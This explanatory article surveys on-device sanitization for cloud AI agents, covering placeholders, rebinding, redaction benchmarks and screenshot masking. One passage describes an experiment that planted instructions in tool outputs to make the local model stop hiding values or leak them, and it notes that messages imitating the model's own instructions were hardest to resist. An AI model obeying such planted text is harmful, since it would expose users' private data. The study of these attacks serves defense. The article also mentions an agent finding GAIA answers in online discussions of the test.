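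People who run agents locally also have to rely mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Abdollahi and colleagues propose secure hardware that would let a company run a closed model on a user's device without revealing the model's parameters. Their prototype added less than 5.15 percent to the running time, but no commercial device had the necessary Arm technology when they published their work in April 2026. The model would still have to fit in the device's memory.

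Both sides of this argument are partly right because they have different tasks in mind. Checking whether Alice can pay her rent will be no harder in 2028 than it is today. A good workstation can probably do it already, and an ordinary laptop or phone should eventually be able to. For such tasks, running the agent only on the device is likely to become the simplest way to keep data from a provider. But if cloud agents learn to handle a whole insurance appeal or a complicated tax return, Alice may want to use one for the tasks that involve her most sensitive documents.

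Better local models would still help. An agent led by a local model would need to call the cloud less often, and a stronger model on the device could take over the sensitive parts of a task, as already happens in some products.

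## How can a cloud model plan with values it never sees?

Alice can answer her rent question by subtracting the rent from her bank balance, whatever the amounts are. A friend could tell her this knowing only that she has a balance and owes rent. The friend needs to know the role of each value, meaning what it stands for in the task. Only the calculation requires the values themselves, and Alice's laptop can do that.

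Yuan and colleagues built PAAC on this distinction. In their version of the example, the device replaces the balance of $1,234 with BALANCE and the rent of $1,000 with RENT. These typed placeholders show what kind of value the device removed, but not the value itself. The cloud model returns the tool call `subtract(BALANCE, RENT)`. The device puts the real numbers back just before it runs the tool, a step called rebinding, and gets 234.

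The cloud model needs the types to plan. If the device had replaced both amounts with the same blank, the model couldn't have told which to subtract from which. But the types also reveal that Alice rents her home. PAAC allows this disclosure and protects only the values.

### How far can planning do without values?

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested planning and calculation separately on school math problems, using Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to write the formula for problems with letters in place of numbers, such as one about a worker who earns $x an hour and works for y minutes. In another, they had to compute a formula that contained the actual numbers.

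When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they made fewer mistakes in choosing a formula than in calculating its result. Step-by-step reasoning improved calculation by an average of 59 percentage points in four of the models, but improved formulas written with letters by only 7. A cloud model that receives placeholders still has to choose the formula, which was the models' stronger skill, and a tool can do the calculation.

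Even so, Llama-3 8B wrote the right formula for only 45.7 percent of the problems with letters, and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8 percent. These models are much weaker than current ones, but errands are also less clearly defined than school problems.

Some plans depend on a value. Suppose Alice wants the agent to pay the rent only if at least $200 would remain. The cloud model can write a short program that makes the comparison, and the laptop can run it. But if each outcome requires a long and different series of steps, the laptop will probably have to send the cloud model the result of the comparison.

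In one of PAAC's published traces, or records of a run, an airline customer believes she bought travel insurance with her ticket. The cloud model looks up her reservation by its placeholder and finds "no" in the insurance field. The sanitizer left that word readable, and the model based its next step on it.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much sanitizing changed the cloud model's plans. They used customer-service tasks for an airline and an online retailer from the τ²-Bench test, and research questions that require web searches and files from the GAIA test. Two unsanitized runs of the same airline task began with the same tool 96 percent of the time. When one of the runs used the strictest privacy setting, this fell to 80.7 percent. In the retail tasks, the similarity in how often the model called each tool fell from 84.4 to 59.4 percent. On GAIA, sanitizing made little difference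 to this measure. The researchers conclude that sanitizing doesn't alter the structure of tool use, but in the customer-service tasks it sometimes seems to.

### One question, step by step

Suppose Alice types both amounts into her question and asks what will be left. PAAC handles the question as follows.

1. **Sanitize the request.** A small model on the laptop finds the two amounts. The laptop records them in a private table and sends the question with placeholders in their place.
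2. **Reason in the cloud.** The cloud model returns its reasoning, a tool call, and a signal if it considers the task finished.
3. **Rebind.** The laptop looks up the placeholders in its table and puts the real values into the call. This step doesn't need a language model.
4. **Run the tool.** The tool does the subtraction and returns 234.
5. **Distill the result.** The small model now acts as a judge. It reads the question, the cloud model's reasoning, the call and the result. It then writes the key findings, some feedback, and its own signal about whether the task is finished.
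6. **Sanitize the findings.** The laptop replaces private values in the findings and feedback. The 234 is new, so it gets its own placeholder.
7. **Send them back, then stop or continue.** The cloud model receives the sanitized findings and feedback. The loop ends if both models have signaled that the task is finished, and otherwise returns to step 2. In the tests, it also ended after 10 rounds.

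The small model then writes Alice's answer on the laptop, using the real values. At each step, the three parties have the following information:

| Step | Cloud model | Laptop | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sanitize | The question with BALANCE and RENT | The original question and the table of values | Nothing |
| 2. Reason | The same question and its own plan | `subtract(BALANCE, RENT)` as well | Nothing |
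| 3. Rebind | Nothing new | `subtract(1234, 1000)` | Nothing |
| 4. Run | Nothing new | The result, 234 | 1,234 and 1,000, without the question |
| 5. Distill | Nothing new | A finding that $234 will be left | Nothing new |
| 6. Sanitize | Nothing new | The finding with REMAINDER in place of 234 | Nothing new |
| 7. Send back | The finding with REMAINDER | Alice's answer, $234 | Nothing new |

The cloud model never learns how much Alice will have left. One published trace works the same way: a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and sells it at a profit. The device's table ends up with six entries, made up of the three numbers in the question and three that the device calculated, including the $70,000 profit.

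The tool still receives the real values, which matters if another company runs it. In another trace, the cloud model received the question "What ENTITY_NOUN_1 produces the most ENTITY_NOUN_2?" and requested a web search using the placeholders. The device restored "U.S. state" and "peaches" before searching, so the search engine received the words that the sanitizer had hidden from the model's provider. This separation would protect the user less if one company ran both the model and the search engine.

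The order of the steps also matters for irreversible actions, because the judge reads a result only after the tool has run. In the airline trace, it objected to transferring the customer to a human agent, but the cloud model's transfer call had already gone through. Only a check between steps 3 and 4 could have kept Matt Robb's address from the keyboard buyer, and PAAC's published procedure has none there.

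### When the amounts are in documents

Alice's question contained no amounts, so the first sanitizing step would find nothing to replace. Once the laptop had opened her statement, the judge would read it and report the closing balance, which would reach the cloud as the placeholder BALANCE. In the next round, the judge would read the landlord's message and report the rent, which would also reach the cloud as a placeholder. The subtraction would follow.

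In this version, distilling protects Alice at least as much as the placeholders do. Her psychotherapist's name stays on the laptop because it isn't in the finding. In the cloud-led arrangement that Han and Saikumar tested, the cloud model could open the statement itself. The drawback of distilling is that a small model selects what to report. If it leaves out the electricity payment due on the 30th, the cloud model can't detect the omission.

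PAAC doesn't always distill. In the published airline and retail traces, when a step only retrieved a record, PAAC skipped the judge and carried the results forward. Many of these records have labeled fields, such as "phone" or "payment method," so the sanitizer can replace values by label without a language model. If PAAC treated Alice's statement this way, the provider could receive the whole month of transactions, with placeholders in some fields, instead of one finding about her balance.

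### How the sanitizer works

A privacy policy lists what the sanitizer should hide. The user sees it as a checklist with entries such as names, dates and prices, and can add others, such as the name of a medical condition. The sanitizer then processes ordinary text in three stages.

First, the small model proposes a list of values to hide, a placeholder for each, and a version of the text with the placeholders filled in. Yuan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that fits on a good laptop.

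Second, a program checks the proposal by putting the values back and comparing the result with the original, character by character. Suppose the model lists MONEY_1 as "$80,000" but leaves the dollar sign in the text, so that it reads "$MONEY_1." Restoring the value produces "$$80,000," and the check fails. The program then discards the model's version, keeps only the proposed values that appear in the original, and makes the replacements itself.

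Third, the program adds the accepted values to a table whose entries it can never change or remove. It replaces and restores values by exact matching against this table, without a language model. It handles longer entries first, so it replaces "John Smith" before "John" and doesn't mistake NAME_10 for NAME_1. A value in the table stays hidden in every later message, even if the small model later fails to recognize it. The table also limits what hostile text in a tool's output can achieve, because the values from the user's request are added before any tool runs.

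This design uses the small model for judgment and ordinary software for everything that has to be exact. But the check tests only whether the replacements can be reversed, so it doesn't catch personal data the model missed. If the model misses the landlord's name, the restored text still matches the original, and the name goes to the provider.

Similarly, in a trace about two rock bands, Local H and For Against, the policy was to hide entities, but the question went to the cloud unchanged. The final table has placeholders for both bands, so the sanitizer evidently recognized them later, after the provider had received the names.

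### Why over-masking is the safer mistake

Yuan and colleagues designed the sanitizer to err on the side of hiding, because the device can't take back what it has sent. Hiding too much can be fixed, since the original text is still on the device. If the cloud model makes mistakes as a result, the judge's feedback can steer it, or the user can relax the policy and try again.

The small model can flag far too many words. In a GAIA trace about birds in a video, it listed "highest," "species," "camera," "bird" and even "on" as numbers. Because entries can't be removed from the table, the program would replace these words in every later message of the task. The agent still found an answer, but a missing "on" or "off" could cause trouble in another task.

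Over-masking is repairable in that the information still exists, but it can still lead an agent to book the wrong flight. At the strictest privacy setting, which hides products and prices as well as personal details, PAAC's success rate on retail tasks fell from 89.8 to 58.5 percent. Some of that loss comes from hiding information the policy said to hide, so better recognition wouldn't recover all of it.

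### Do the placeholders come back intact?

Rebinding works only if the cloud model returns the placeholders in a form the device can recognize. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested this with invented contracts, letters and medical summaries. Two models wrote summaries and replies from the sanitized documents, and Beskorovainyi's software then replaced the placeholders with the original values. In English, it correctly replaced at least 99 percent of the placeholders across 760 answers.

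In Russian, the software restored only 94.6 percent of the placeholders for names. Russian names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, and the software often produced the wrong form of a surname. An earlier version had also failed to restore placeholders when the model dropped one of the brackets around them.

These tests involved letters and summaries, not tool calls, and didn't check whether each value returned to the right place. This could matter a good deal for an agent, since `subtract(RENT, BALANCE)` would restore perfectly but wrongly show that Alice is $234 short.

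A device can try to recognize damaged placeholders, as Beskorovainyi's software does, or refuse them. *PromptGraph* (2026) refuses them. The device restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the private table and passes further local checks, and it leaves any placeholder that the cloud model has rewritten or invented unchanged. Refusing is probably better for tool calls. A call with an unresolved placeholder will usually fail visibly, and the cloud model can try again, but a wrong guess could send one person's account number to someone else.

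### Why the device has to run the tools

After the device replaces values with placeholders, a component on the trusted side of the boundary has to restore the real values before a tool runs. A calculator can't subtract RENT from BALANCE, and a bank can't send money to ACCOUNT_1.

The tool's output can also leak private data. It may contain the values the device just restored, along with new private details that nobody has listed yet. Sanitizing the request would achieve very little if this output went straight to the cloud model, so something trusted has to filter it first.

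Those two jobs, restoring values and reading results, make up most of executing a plan. The reasoning can stay in the cloud because it can work with placeholders. The split between reasoning and execution is therefore a consequence of sanitizing. *PlanTwin* (2026) uses a similar split, in which the cloud plans over an abstract description of the user's files and the device carries out the plan on the real ones.

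The small model has a demanding role in this split, so PAAC keeps the work manageable by showing it only the current step. On a laptop with Apple's M4 Pro chip, the compressed model needed 7.5 GB of memory and took about 47 seconds on a typical airline task. The first sanitizing step took 29.6 seconds because the request included the customer's full record, and the model had to write most of it out again with placeholders. Later steps took a few seconds each.

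Neither model has enough information to decide alone when to stop. The cloud model has the whole plan without the real results, and the small model has only the real results of one step, without the whole plan, so PAAC stops only when both agree. Yuan and colleagues compared this rule with letting either model decide alone, using three sets of tasks and four planning methods. Averaged across privacy settings, requiring agreement gave the highest success rate in 7 of the 12 combinations, tied for the highest in 3, and did worse than at least one model deciding alone in 2. The tests seem to have used only about 20 tasks per set, so the advantage is modest and uncertain.

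### Does the split help without sanitizing?

Yuan and colleagues also ran PAAC with sanitizing switched off, so the cloud model, Gemini 3 Flash, received the real values. The small model still judged and distilled the results. This test measures the effect of the division of labor alone.

| Success rate without sanitizing | Cloud model alone | PAAC, same planning method | PAAC, parallel planning |
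|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 115 tasks | 59.6% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | 88.7% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| GAIA, 20 tasks | 48.3% | 58.3% | 60.0% |

The cloud model plans one step at a time in the first two columns of results. In the last column, it makes a longer plan and can carry out several steps at once.

The paper states that PAAC beats the cloud model alone on all three sets of tasks, but its results support this only for parallel planning. When PAAC and the cloud model used the same planning method, PAAC scored 4 points lower on the airline tasks, or about two tasks out of 50. The parallel version led by 1.3 points on those tasks, which is less than one task, and that comparison changes the planning method as well as the division of labor.

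The retail gain, about 35 of the 115 tasks, is much too large to be chance. The paper credits the judge, which shortens the results and catches errors. This may be right, because the cloud model alone solved 82.5 percent of the retail tasks at least once in three attempts. It could often solve a task but not consistently, and a second opinion can help with that. However, PAAC skipped the judge in both steps of the one retail trace in the paper, so the judge may not be the whole explanation. The gain was also smaller when both used the same rule-based sanitizer at the strictest setting. PAAC then solved 35.1 percent of the retail tasks, compared with 28.4 percent for the cloud model alone.

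The GAIA gain is less certain because it was measured on 20 questions. In the trace about birds, the agent also found the answer partly in online discussions of the GAIA test, so this success is weak evidence that it can plan. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers in all these tests by comparing them with the correct ones, so it could pass an agent that described the right outcome without having carried it out.

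The cloud model, Gemini 3 Flash, is also no longer among the best. Epoch AI ranked it 4th of 152 models at its release in December 2025, but it has since fallen to 61st. Princeton's *Provider*, a page of test results for Google's models, lists a GAIA score of 79.2 percent for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test conditions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a stronger cloud model probably gains less from a small model's help. Privacy is therefore the main reason to split the work.

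### What the cloud model can no longer use

A city is harder to hide than a balance because the cloud model knows a lot about Lisbon but nothing useful about the number 1,234. If Alice asks for a weekend plan and the device replaces the city with CITY_1, the cloud model can't suggest a neighborhood, warn her about the hills or recall which museums close on Mondays. Yuan and colleagues give travel planning as an example of this limit. Without tools for web searches, maps and flights, the cloud model has no other way to get this information.

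The same problem arises with products and medicines. If Alice asks whether MEDICATION_1 is safe to take with MEDICATION_2, the cloud model can plan a search for interactions, as it did for the peaches, and the laptop can run the search with the real names. But the small model then has to read the results and judge which warnings matter, which is the kind of work Alice wanted the stronger model to do.

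The cloud model's usefulness depends on what the sanitizer leaves in place. In a medical trace, the sanitizer hid a patient's age, medications and earlier conditions, but left a phrase describing the results of a kidney biopsy. The cloud model recognized the phrase as typical of a particular disease and proposed a diagnosis. Hiding the phrase as well would have protected the patient better, but it would have removed the best evidence the model had for a diagnosis.

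## Which ways of sanitizing survive tool use?

Software could hide Alice's balance and rent from a cloud model by replacing the amounts with typed placeholders, vague descriptions or false numbers. Any method has to remove the sensitive item from what the provider receives and still let the agent act. Deleting Alice's whole question would hide the amounts but leave the agent with nothing to act on.

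The table shows how five methods might treat the sentence "My balance is $1,234 and my rent is $1,000." The last method suits access keys better than amounts, so its row uses a key.

| Method | What the cloud model might receive | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and name detection | "My balance is MONEY_1 and my rent is MONEY_2" | Misses items outside its fixed categories |
| Rewriting by a local model | "I have a certain balance and owe a certain rent" | Leaves items in, or removes details that tools need |
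| Noisy substitution | "My balance is $1,500 and my rent is $980" | The cloud model calculates with false values |
| Typed placeholders | "My balance is BALANCE and my rent is RENT" | The local model misses items or hides too much |
| Realistic substitutes | A fake key in the same format as the real one | Misses keys that appear in pieces, unless the device tracks them |

All five methods first find sensitive items and then replace them. Yuan and colleagues point out that good replacements can't make up for poor detection, because anything the detector misses stays in the text unchanged. If a text contains *S* sensitive items and the detector finds a share *r* of them, at least (1 − *r*) × *S* items leak on average.

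### How likely is a clean transcript?

Suppose Alice's statement and messages contain 40 sensitive items, and the detector has a 5 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, so at least one item gets through about 87 percent of the time. To keep that chance below 10 percent, the detector could miss no more than about one item in 380.

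Real misses are correlated. A detector that misses the landlord's surname once will probably miss it every time it appears. This makes a completely clean transcript more likely than calculated, but it also means a bad transcript can leak many items at once.

The other two assumptions are not pessimistic, because forty items is a modest number for real paperwork and most detectors miss more than 5 percent.

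### Pattern and name detection

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, and spaCy, a free language-processing library, are common choices for detecting personal data. Both use a small trained model to label the names of people, places and organizations. Presidio also includes patterns for items with a regular format, such as email addresses, and developers often add similar patterns to spaCy.

Yuan and colleagues tested these tools on 1,000 short texts with the personal data already marked. They also had three large models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash) write detection rules after seeing five examples, then combined the three sets of rules. The table shows how often personal data remained readable afterward.

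| Detector | Emails | Names | Credentials | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, best version overall | 0% | 25.8% | 64.2% | 33.1% |
| spaCy with handwritten rules, best version overall | 4.5% | 23.0% | 76.9% | 21.1% |
| Rules written by three large models | 0.4% | 5.6% | 63.0% | 13.3% |
| PAAC | 1.9% | 14.6% | 23.4% | 9.7% |

Email addresses are easier to recognize than passwords because they follow a standard format. The large models' rules seem to do well on names, but partly because GPT-5 wrote a rule that hides runs of capitalized words. 80 percent of the items its rules hid as names were not names. Such a rule might be harmless in an archive, but it could remove the name of an airline that an agent was supposed to check.

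Pattern detection sometimes leaks less than PAAC's local language model. In general-knowledge questions where the policy was to hide entities, pattern detection leaked 6.3 percent and PAAC leaked 42 percent. Pattern detection also did slightly better on the numbers in school math problems, leaking 9.7 percent compared with PAAC's 13.4 percent. But in a set of family puzzles that puts names in square brackets, pattern detection leaked 39.4 percent of the names and PAAC leaked none. In one puzzle, pattern detection hid Michael but left Clarence and Emily.

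Long documents are harder to sanitize. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, including bank statements, medical notes and server logs. The median document has 108 marked passages, compared with 3 in a popular collection of short texts. Each marked passage is either something that software should always hide or something that is sensitive only in some contexts. For example, a phone number in a public directory needs less protection than the same number in a medical record.

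The score rises when a model hides mandatory items and falls when it hides harmless text. If a document has 10 mandatory items, and a model hides 9 of them along with 3 harmless phrases, it scores roughly 9 ÷ (10 + 3) = 0.69. Large models that edited the documents with tools had the best average, 0.71. Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that OpenAI released in 2026 for this purpose, scored 0.58. The best small text-generating model scored 0.45.

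The best detectors are therefore models too large to run on Alice's laptop. To use one, she would have to send it the unfiltered documents, exposing the personal data she is trying to protect.

Human judgment can't fully settle what to hide either. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to mark what they would remove from parts of the documents. The participants hid 89.4 percent of the mandatory items and left 94.1 percent of the harmless text alone. They hid 47.7 percent of the context-dependent items on average, but some hid nearly all of them and others hardly any. A sanitizer with one fixed policy will therefore be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

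### Rewriting the whole request

A local model can rewrite a request in general terms instead of replacing individual words, as the 2025 system PAPILLON does. This approach is flexible because the user can describe what to hide in ordinary language. The rewritten request also reads naturally.

In Yuan and colleagues' examples, PAPILLON rewrote the math problem about a man who renovates a house so that he buys it "for a certain amount" and spends "a certain amount" on repairs. This removes the numbers and leaves no way to refer to them. A cloud model can still explain how to calculate a profit, but it can't write a tool call that specifies which amount to subtract from which. The device would need to run its own model again to turn the explanation into an action. In other examples, PAPILLON returned the text unchanged, including all three names in a family puzzle.

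*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests rewriting more broadly, using 514 emails and student essays and a list of 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. For each text, a written policy determined which facts were sensitive. After a model edited the text, another model checked which facts a reader could still infer. This is a stricter test than searching for the original words, because text can reveal facts it doesn't state. For example, someone who mentions attending meetings at a company probably works there, but a filter might look only for the company's name.

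Masking individual words removed only 36 to 52 percent of the sensitive facts, depending on the model, and kept 73 to 85 percent of the harmless ones. Rewriting removed more. GPT-5-mini removed the most, 80.9 percent, by rewriting each text twice, but kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless facts. An agent working from such a text might have the fact that Alice owes rent but not the due date.

Rewriting may also work less well on an agent's transcript than on a finished document. Jeon and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-nano, a small cloud model, received texts one piece at a time rather than whole, the share of sensitive facts it removed fell from 64.1 to 55.2 percent. A model working this way can miss sentences that become revealing only in light of later ones, and an agent's documents also arrive piece by piece. However, the share of harmless facts that survived rose from 52.6 to 60.9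 percent, so the model may just have edited less.

### Noisy substitution

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces sensitive items with random alternatives and is designed for single questions to a chatbot. Software on the device first looks for named items and signs that the question is personal. For example, Tokyo is harmless in a question about which country it is in, but not in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo." The device then sends the question to the cloud, answers it locally, or has the local and cloud models collaborate.

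When the models collaborate, the device makes two random draws for each sensitive item, one for its category and one for its value. Each draw keeps the original with probability

*p* = *e*^ε / (*e*^ε + *K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of options and ε controls the noise. With 10 options and ε = 2, a draw keeps the original about 45 percent of the time. The provider can't tell which items are real, and this uncertainty is what the method's formal privacy guarantee rests on. The cloud model writes an outline of an answer, and the local model completes it with the details of the original question.

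An outline can work well for travel advice. In a tool call, false values cause trouble. Suppose the device changes Alice's balance to $1,500 and her rent to $980, as in an example from Yuan and colleagues. The cloud model can do simple arithmetic, so it may skip the subtraction tool and answer directly:

1,500 − 980 = 520

The device's private table can turn 1,500 back into 1,234 and 980 back into 1,000, but it has no entry for 520. Alice would read that she will have $520 left, $286 too much. Neither she nor the cloud model would have any sign of the error. Placeholders avoid it because a model can't do arithmetic on BALANCE and RENT, so it has to call the tool.

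Yuan and colleagues tested two remedies on school math problems. They told the cloud model that the numbers were false and that it should pass them to tools without calculating. They also had the device run every tool twice, once with the false numbers to keep the transcript consistent and once with the real ones to get the right answer. With both remedies, the model solved 62 to 70 percent of the problems, depending on the amount of noise. It solved 34 to 38 percent without the instruction, and 1 to 3 percent when each tool ran once. The model solved 86 percent when the device used plain masking.

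The device can safely run a calculator twice, but it can't send Alice's landlord two payments, one of $980 and one of $1,000. If a tool changes something in the world, its first run would have to be simulated.

False names did much less damage than false numbers. On the family puzzles, the model scored 61 to 67 percent with false names, compared with 67.7 percent with masking. The tools only had to look up how two people were related, and the device could swap the names back afterward.

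### How did the methods do on complete tasks?

Yuan and colleagues compared four of the methods on the airline, retail and GAIA tasks, with Qwen3-4B on the device and Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. They used four privacy levels. P0 hides nothing, and P1 hides only internal records or uploaded files. P2 adds standard identifiers such as names, emails and dates, and P3 adds open-ended categories such as products and search results.

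To measure leakage, they asked three large models to list the private items in each request, then counted how many appeared word for word in the text sent to the cloud. These are the results for the 115 retail tasks:

| Method | Success at P0 | Success at P3 | Average success | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC, typed placeholders | 89.8% | 58.5% | 76.3% | 10.9% |
| Pattern detection with the cloud model | 59.6% | 28.4% | 44.8% | 36.6% |
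| PAPILLON, rewriting | 40.4% | 39.8% | 38.9% | 95.3% |
| PRISM, noisy substitution | 32.5% | 10.5% | 21.3% | 41.8% |

Average success covers all four levels, while average leakage covers only P2 and P3, because the requests contain nothing to protect at the lower levels. PAPILLON's success rate hardly changed as the policy became stricter, probably because PAPILLON let almost everything through.

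PAAC's lead in the table overstates how much better it sanitizes. PAPILLON and PRISM were already far behind at P0, where no method was hiding anything. Neither was built for agents, so both had to be adapted with tool calls and a loop, which may partly explain their low scores.

A fairer comparison keeps PAAC's division of labor and changes only the sanitizer. At P3, PAAC with pattern detection solved 35.1 percent of the retail tasks and leaked 51.5 percent of the private items. With its own sanitizer and parallel planning, it solved 57.9 percent and leaked 16.9 percent. Better detection therefore improved both task success and privacy. Pattern detection has no category for products, so it hides whole noun phrases instead. The cloud model then loses much of the request, while order numbers and parts of addresses still reach it.

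At the levels in between, P1 and P2, PAAC solved 87.7 and 69.3 percent of the retail tasks. So the largest drop came when it began hiding ordinary identifiers, which is the least most users would expect of a sanitizer.

PAAC's advantage was less clear on the other tasks. On the airline tasks, pattern detection with the cloud model had a slightly higher average success rate than PAAC (75.7 versus 73.2 percent), but it leaked 48.7 percent of the private items, compared with 10.7 percent for PAAC. On GAIA, pattern detection did slightly better on both measures, solving 42.5 percent of tasks and leaking 16 percent of private items, while PAAC solved 39.6 percent and leaked about 20 percent. Parallel planning raised PAAC's success to 59.6 percent and its leakage to 25.1 percent. The test used only 20 GAIA tasks, so small differences mean little, but PAAC's leakage on them is still notable.

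All these leakage rates are probably too low for an agent like Alice's because of how leaks were counted. A search for exact matches finds "$1,234" but not "a little over twelve hundred dollars." The three models also listed only the items in the request, so the rates don't seem to include private details that first appeared in a tool's output, as Alice's private details do.

Tool outputs can also contain text written to defeat the sanitizer. Yuan and colleagues planted instructions in tool outputs for the small model to stop hiding values or to copy them into its findings. No more than 0.2 percent of the sensitive items leaked as a result. The model had the most trouble resisting messages that imitated its own instructions. In one test with names, it rejected only about 16 percent of these messages, but the sanitizer still hid the names in the rest.

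This result is encouraging, but the attacks targeted values from the user's question, which PAAC had already added to its private table. PAAC can't add the contents of Alice's statement until the laptop opens it, so a hostile message in the same batch of tool output might be more likely to succeed.

### Substitutes that keep the format

PAAC's placeholders work well when a tool needs a number or a name, but an agent that handles files also needs each file's type and location. SlotGuard, from Xia and Park, keeps clues to both. It turns `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The new path shows the cloud model that the file is a PDF in a legal folder, but not whose it is or that Bob may lose his job. The folder and file type still reveal something, but the path would be less usable without them.

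SlotGuard treats passwords and access keys differently, replacing each with a random fake in the same format. The realistic fake lets the model continue normally. If the model receives the word API_KEY in place of a key, it may treat the key as missing or write a command that no longer works.

Like PAAC, SlotGuard keeps a private table of real values and their replacements. It also records related forms of these values, such as a key that appears inside a web address or in two separate pieces. When the cloud model returns a tool call, the device checks that each replacement for a file or folder is in the table, has the right type, and points to a permitted location. It then restores the real path. For a key, the device inserts the real value only where the tool needs it and doesn't write it back into the transcript. If the model invents a key, the device treats it as ordinary text.

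Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions, and SlotGuard leaked none of them. Typed placeholders leaked 23.5 percent, as did realistic fakes without SlotGuard's record of related forms. In both cases, the leaked credentials were the 200 that Xia and Park had split into pieces, so SlotGuard prevented these leaks by tracking the pieces, not by making the fakes realistic.

The format mattered for getting work done. In 200 artificial tasks, the cloud models had the following success rates:

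| Cloud model | No protection | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction replaces an item with an uninformative word such as PATH, and with it the models completed only 5 of the 200 tasks. The typed placeholders, copied from those of an existing tool, VibeGuard, gave each item's category followed by a code. They did better but also hid folders and file types. A second test used file references from a benchmark of office work, and SlotGuard again did about as well as no protection with three of the four models. That test checked only whether the model chose the right file, not whether it finished the job.

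The two systems protect values that agents use differently, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with PAAC's success with typed placeholders. An agent copies a key without needing to interpret it, so a realistic fake is ideal. But the cloud model might calculate with Alice's balance, and a realistic fake would then bring back the $520 mistake. A file path falls between the two because the model needs parts of it but not the owner's name. A general-purpose sanitizer would probably need a different kind of replacement for each of these three kinds of value.

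SlotGuard's result of zero also needs some caution. The researchers designed both the system and the artificial sessions, and they didn't test an attacker who tries to reconstruct the hidden values. Detection is still the weak point. In a separate test with 30 file names, SlotGuard's built-in rules found only 40 percent of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised this to 100 percent but took about 0.7 seconds per check, while the rules alone process a typical agent turn in about 14 millionths of a second. In another test, SlotGuard handled 23 of 24 difficult inputs correctly but missed the path to an administrator's private login key.

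### Masking screenshots

Software must find the text in a screenshot before it can replace any of it, and much of what a screenshot reveals isn't text. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that determines which parts of a phone's screen an agent needs to see. If Alice asks the agent to send a beach photo to Bob, a local model first lists what the task requires, including Bob and the photo. The system then identifies what kind of screen is open. By default, it shows everything in a settings menu, hides the pictures in a photo gallery, and hides both text and pictures in a list of chats.

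CAPED then uncovers the parts that match the task. It searches the text for Bob's name or closely related words, and a local model checks whether each picture shows a beach. CAPED also replaces names with placeholders, using the same ones in the task and on the screen so that the agent can match them. If the agent tries to tap a hidden area, CAPED can prompt Alice to decide whether to reveal it.

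To test the system, Shen and colleagues planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks. Another model then tried to infer those facts from the screenshots sent to the cloud. The leakage rates below give more weight to sensitive subjects such as health and money, exclude facts the task required, and cover only tasks the agent fully completed.

| Protection | Tasks fully completed, out of 28 | Planted facts leaked |
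|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 76.6% |
| Text replacement only | 24 | 75.2% |
| CAPED | 25 | 26.8% |
| CAPED without the list of what the task needs | 9 | 2.8% |

Replacing text alone barely helped, because thumbnails and shopping recommendations still revealed the planted facts. The low leakage rate in the last row is misleading because, without the list, the system hid so much that the agent usually couldn't do its job.

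Leakage fell much more in apps built for the test than in real ones. In Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, it fell only from 43.3 to 34.7 percent. These apps mix the item a task needs with many similar items, so uncovering one email or photo tends to expose its neighbors. Only nine tasks used these apps, but those tasks are the closest to what a real user would ask for.

With CAPED, an agent also completed fewer of AndroidWorld's 116 ordinary phone tasks: 64 (55.2 percent) with masked screenshots, down from 77 (66.4 percent) with normal ones. In the failures the researchers examined, CAPED had seldom covered a button the agent needed. More often, the altered screen led the agent to try a different approach or use up its limited number of steps. The prototype shows the whole screen when it doesn't recognize the type of app, which helps the agent but leaves those apps unprotected.

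CAPED normally decides by itself what to show. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the device three choices before it sends a screenshot: allow it, mask part of it, or ask the user. The device bases its choice on the task, the recipient, the user's role and a set of stored rules. If Alice repeatedly cancels an action or edits what the agent was about to share, MaskClaw can also turn her correction into a new rule, which it tests before adopting.

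On 832 artificial screens, MaskClaw raised the share of correct decisions from 53.3 to 71.7 percent. The starting score was barely better than that of a program that always masks, which would have been correct on 438 screens, or 52.6 percent. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent could still finish its task after these decisions. Asking the user was the right choice for only 80 screens, or just under 10 percent, but at that rate an agent that takes a screenshot at every step would still interrupt Alice about twice in a 20-step errand.

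## What other ways are there to divide the work between device and cloud?

Any personal data that a sanitizer misses goes to the provider with the rest of the text. A device can avoid sending most of that text by giving the cloud model a narrower job. For Alice's rent question, the cloud model could plan from a list that describes her documents only by type, or write a program for her laptop to run on the documents themselves. If she needed a dentist, it could search for practices and leave the booking to her laptop. A narrower job usually exposes less data but makes less use of the stronger cloud model.

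### Planning from a description of the files

With *PlanTwin*, the cloud model plans from a graph. Each point in the graph stands for a file or record on the device, and each link shows how two of them are related. Software on the device builds the graph in four stages:

1. It works out what kind of object each file is and what an agent could use it for. Fixed rules can do this, or a small local model.
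2. It removes names, email addresses, file paths, passwords and other identifiers.
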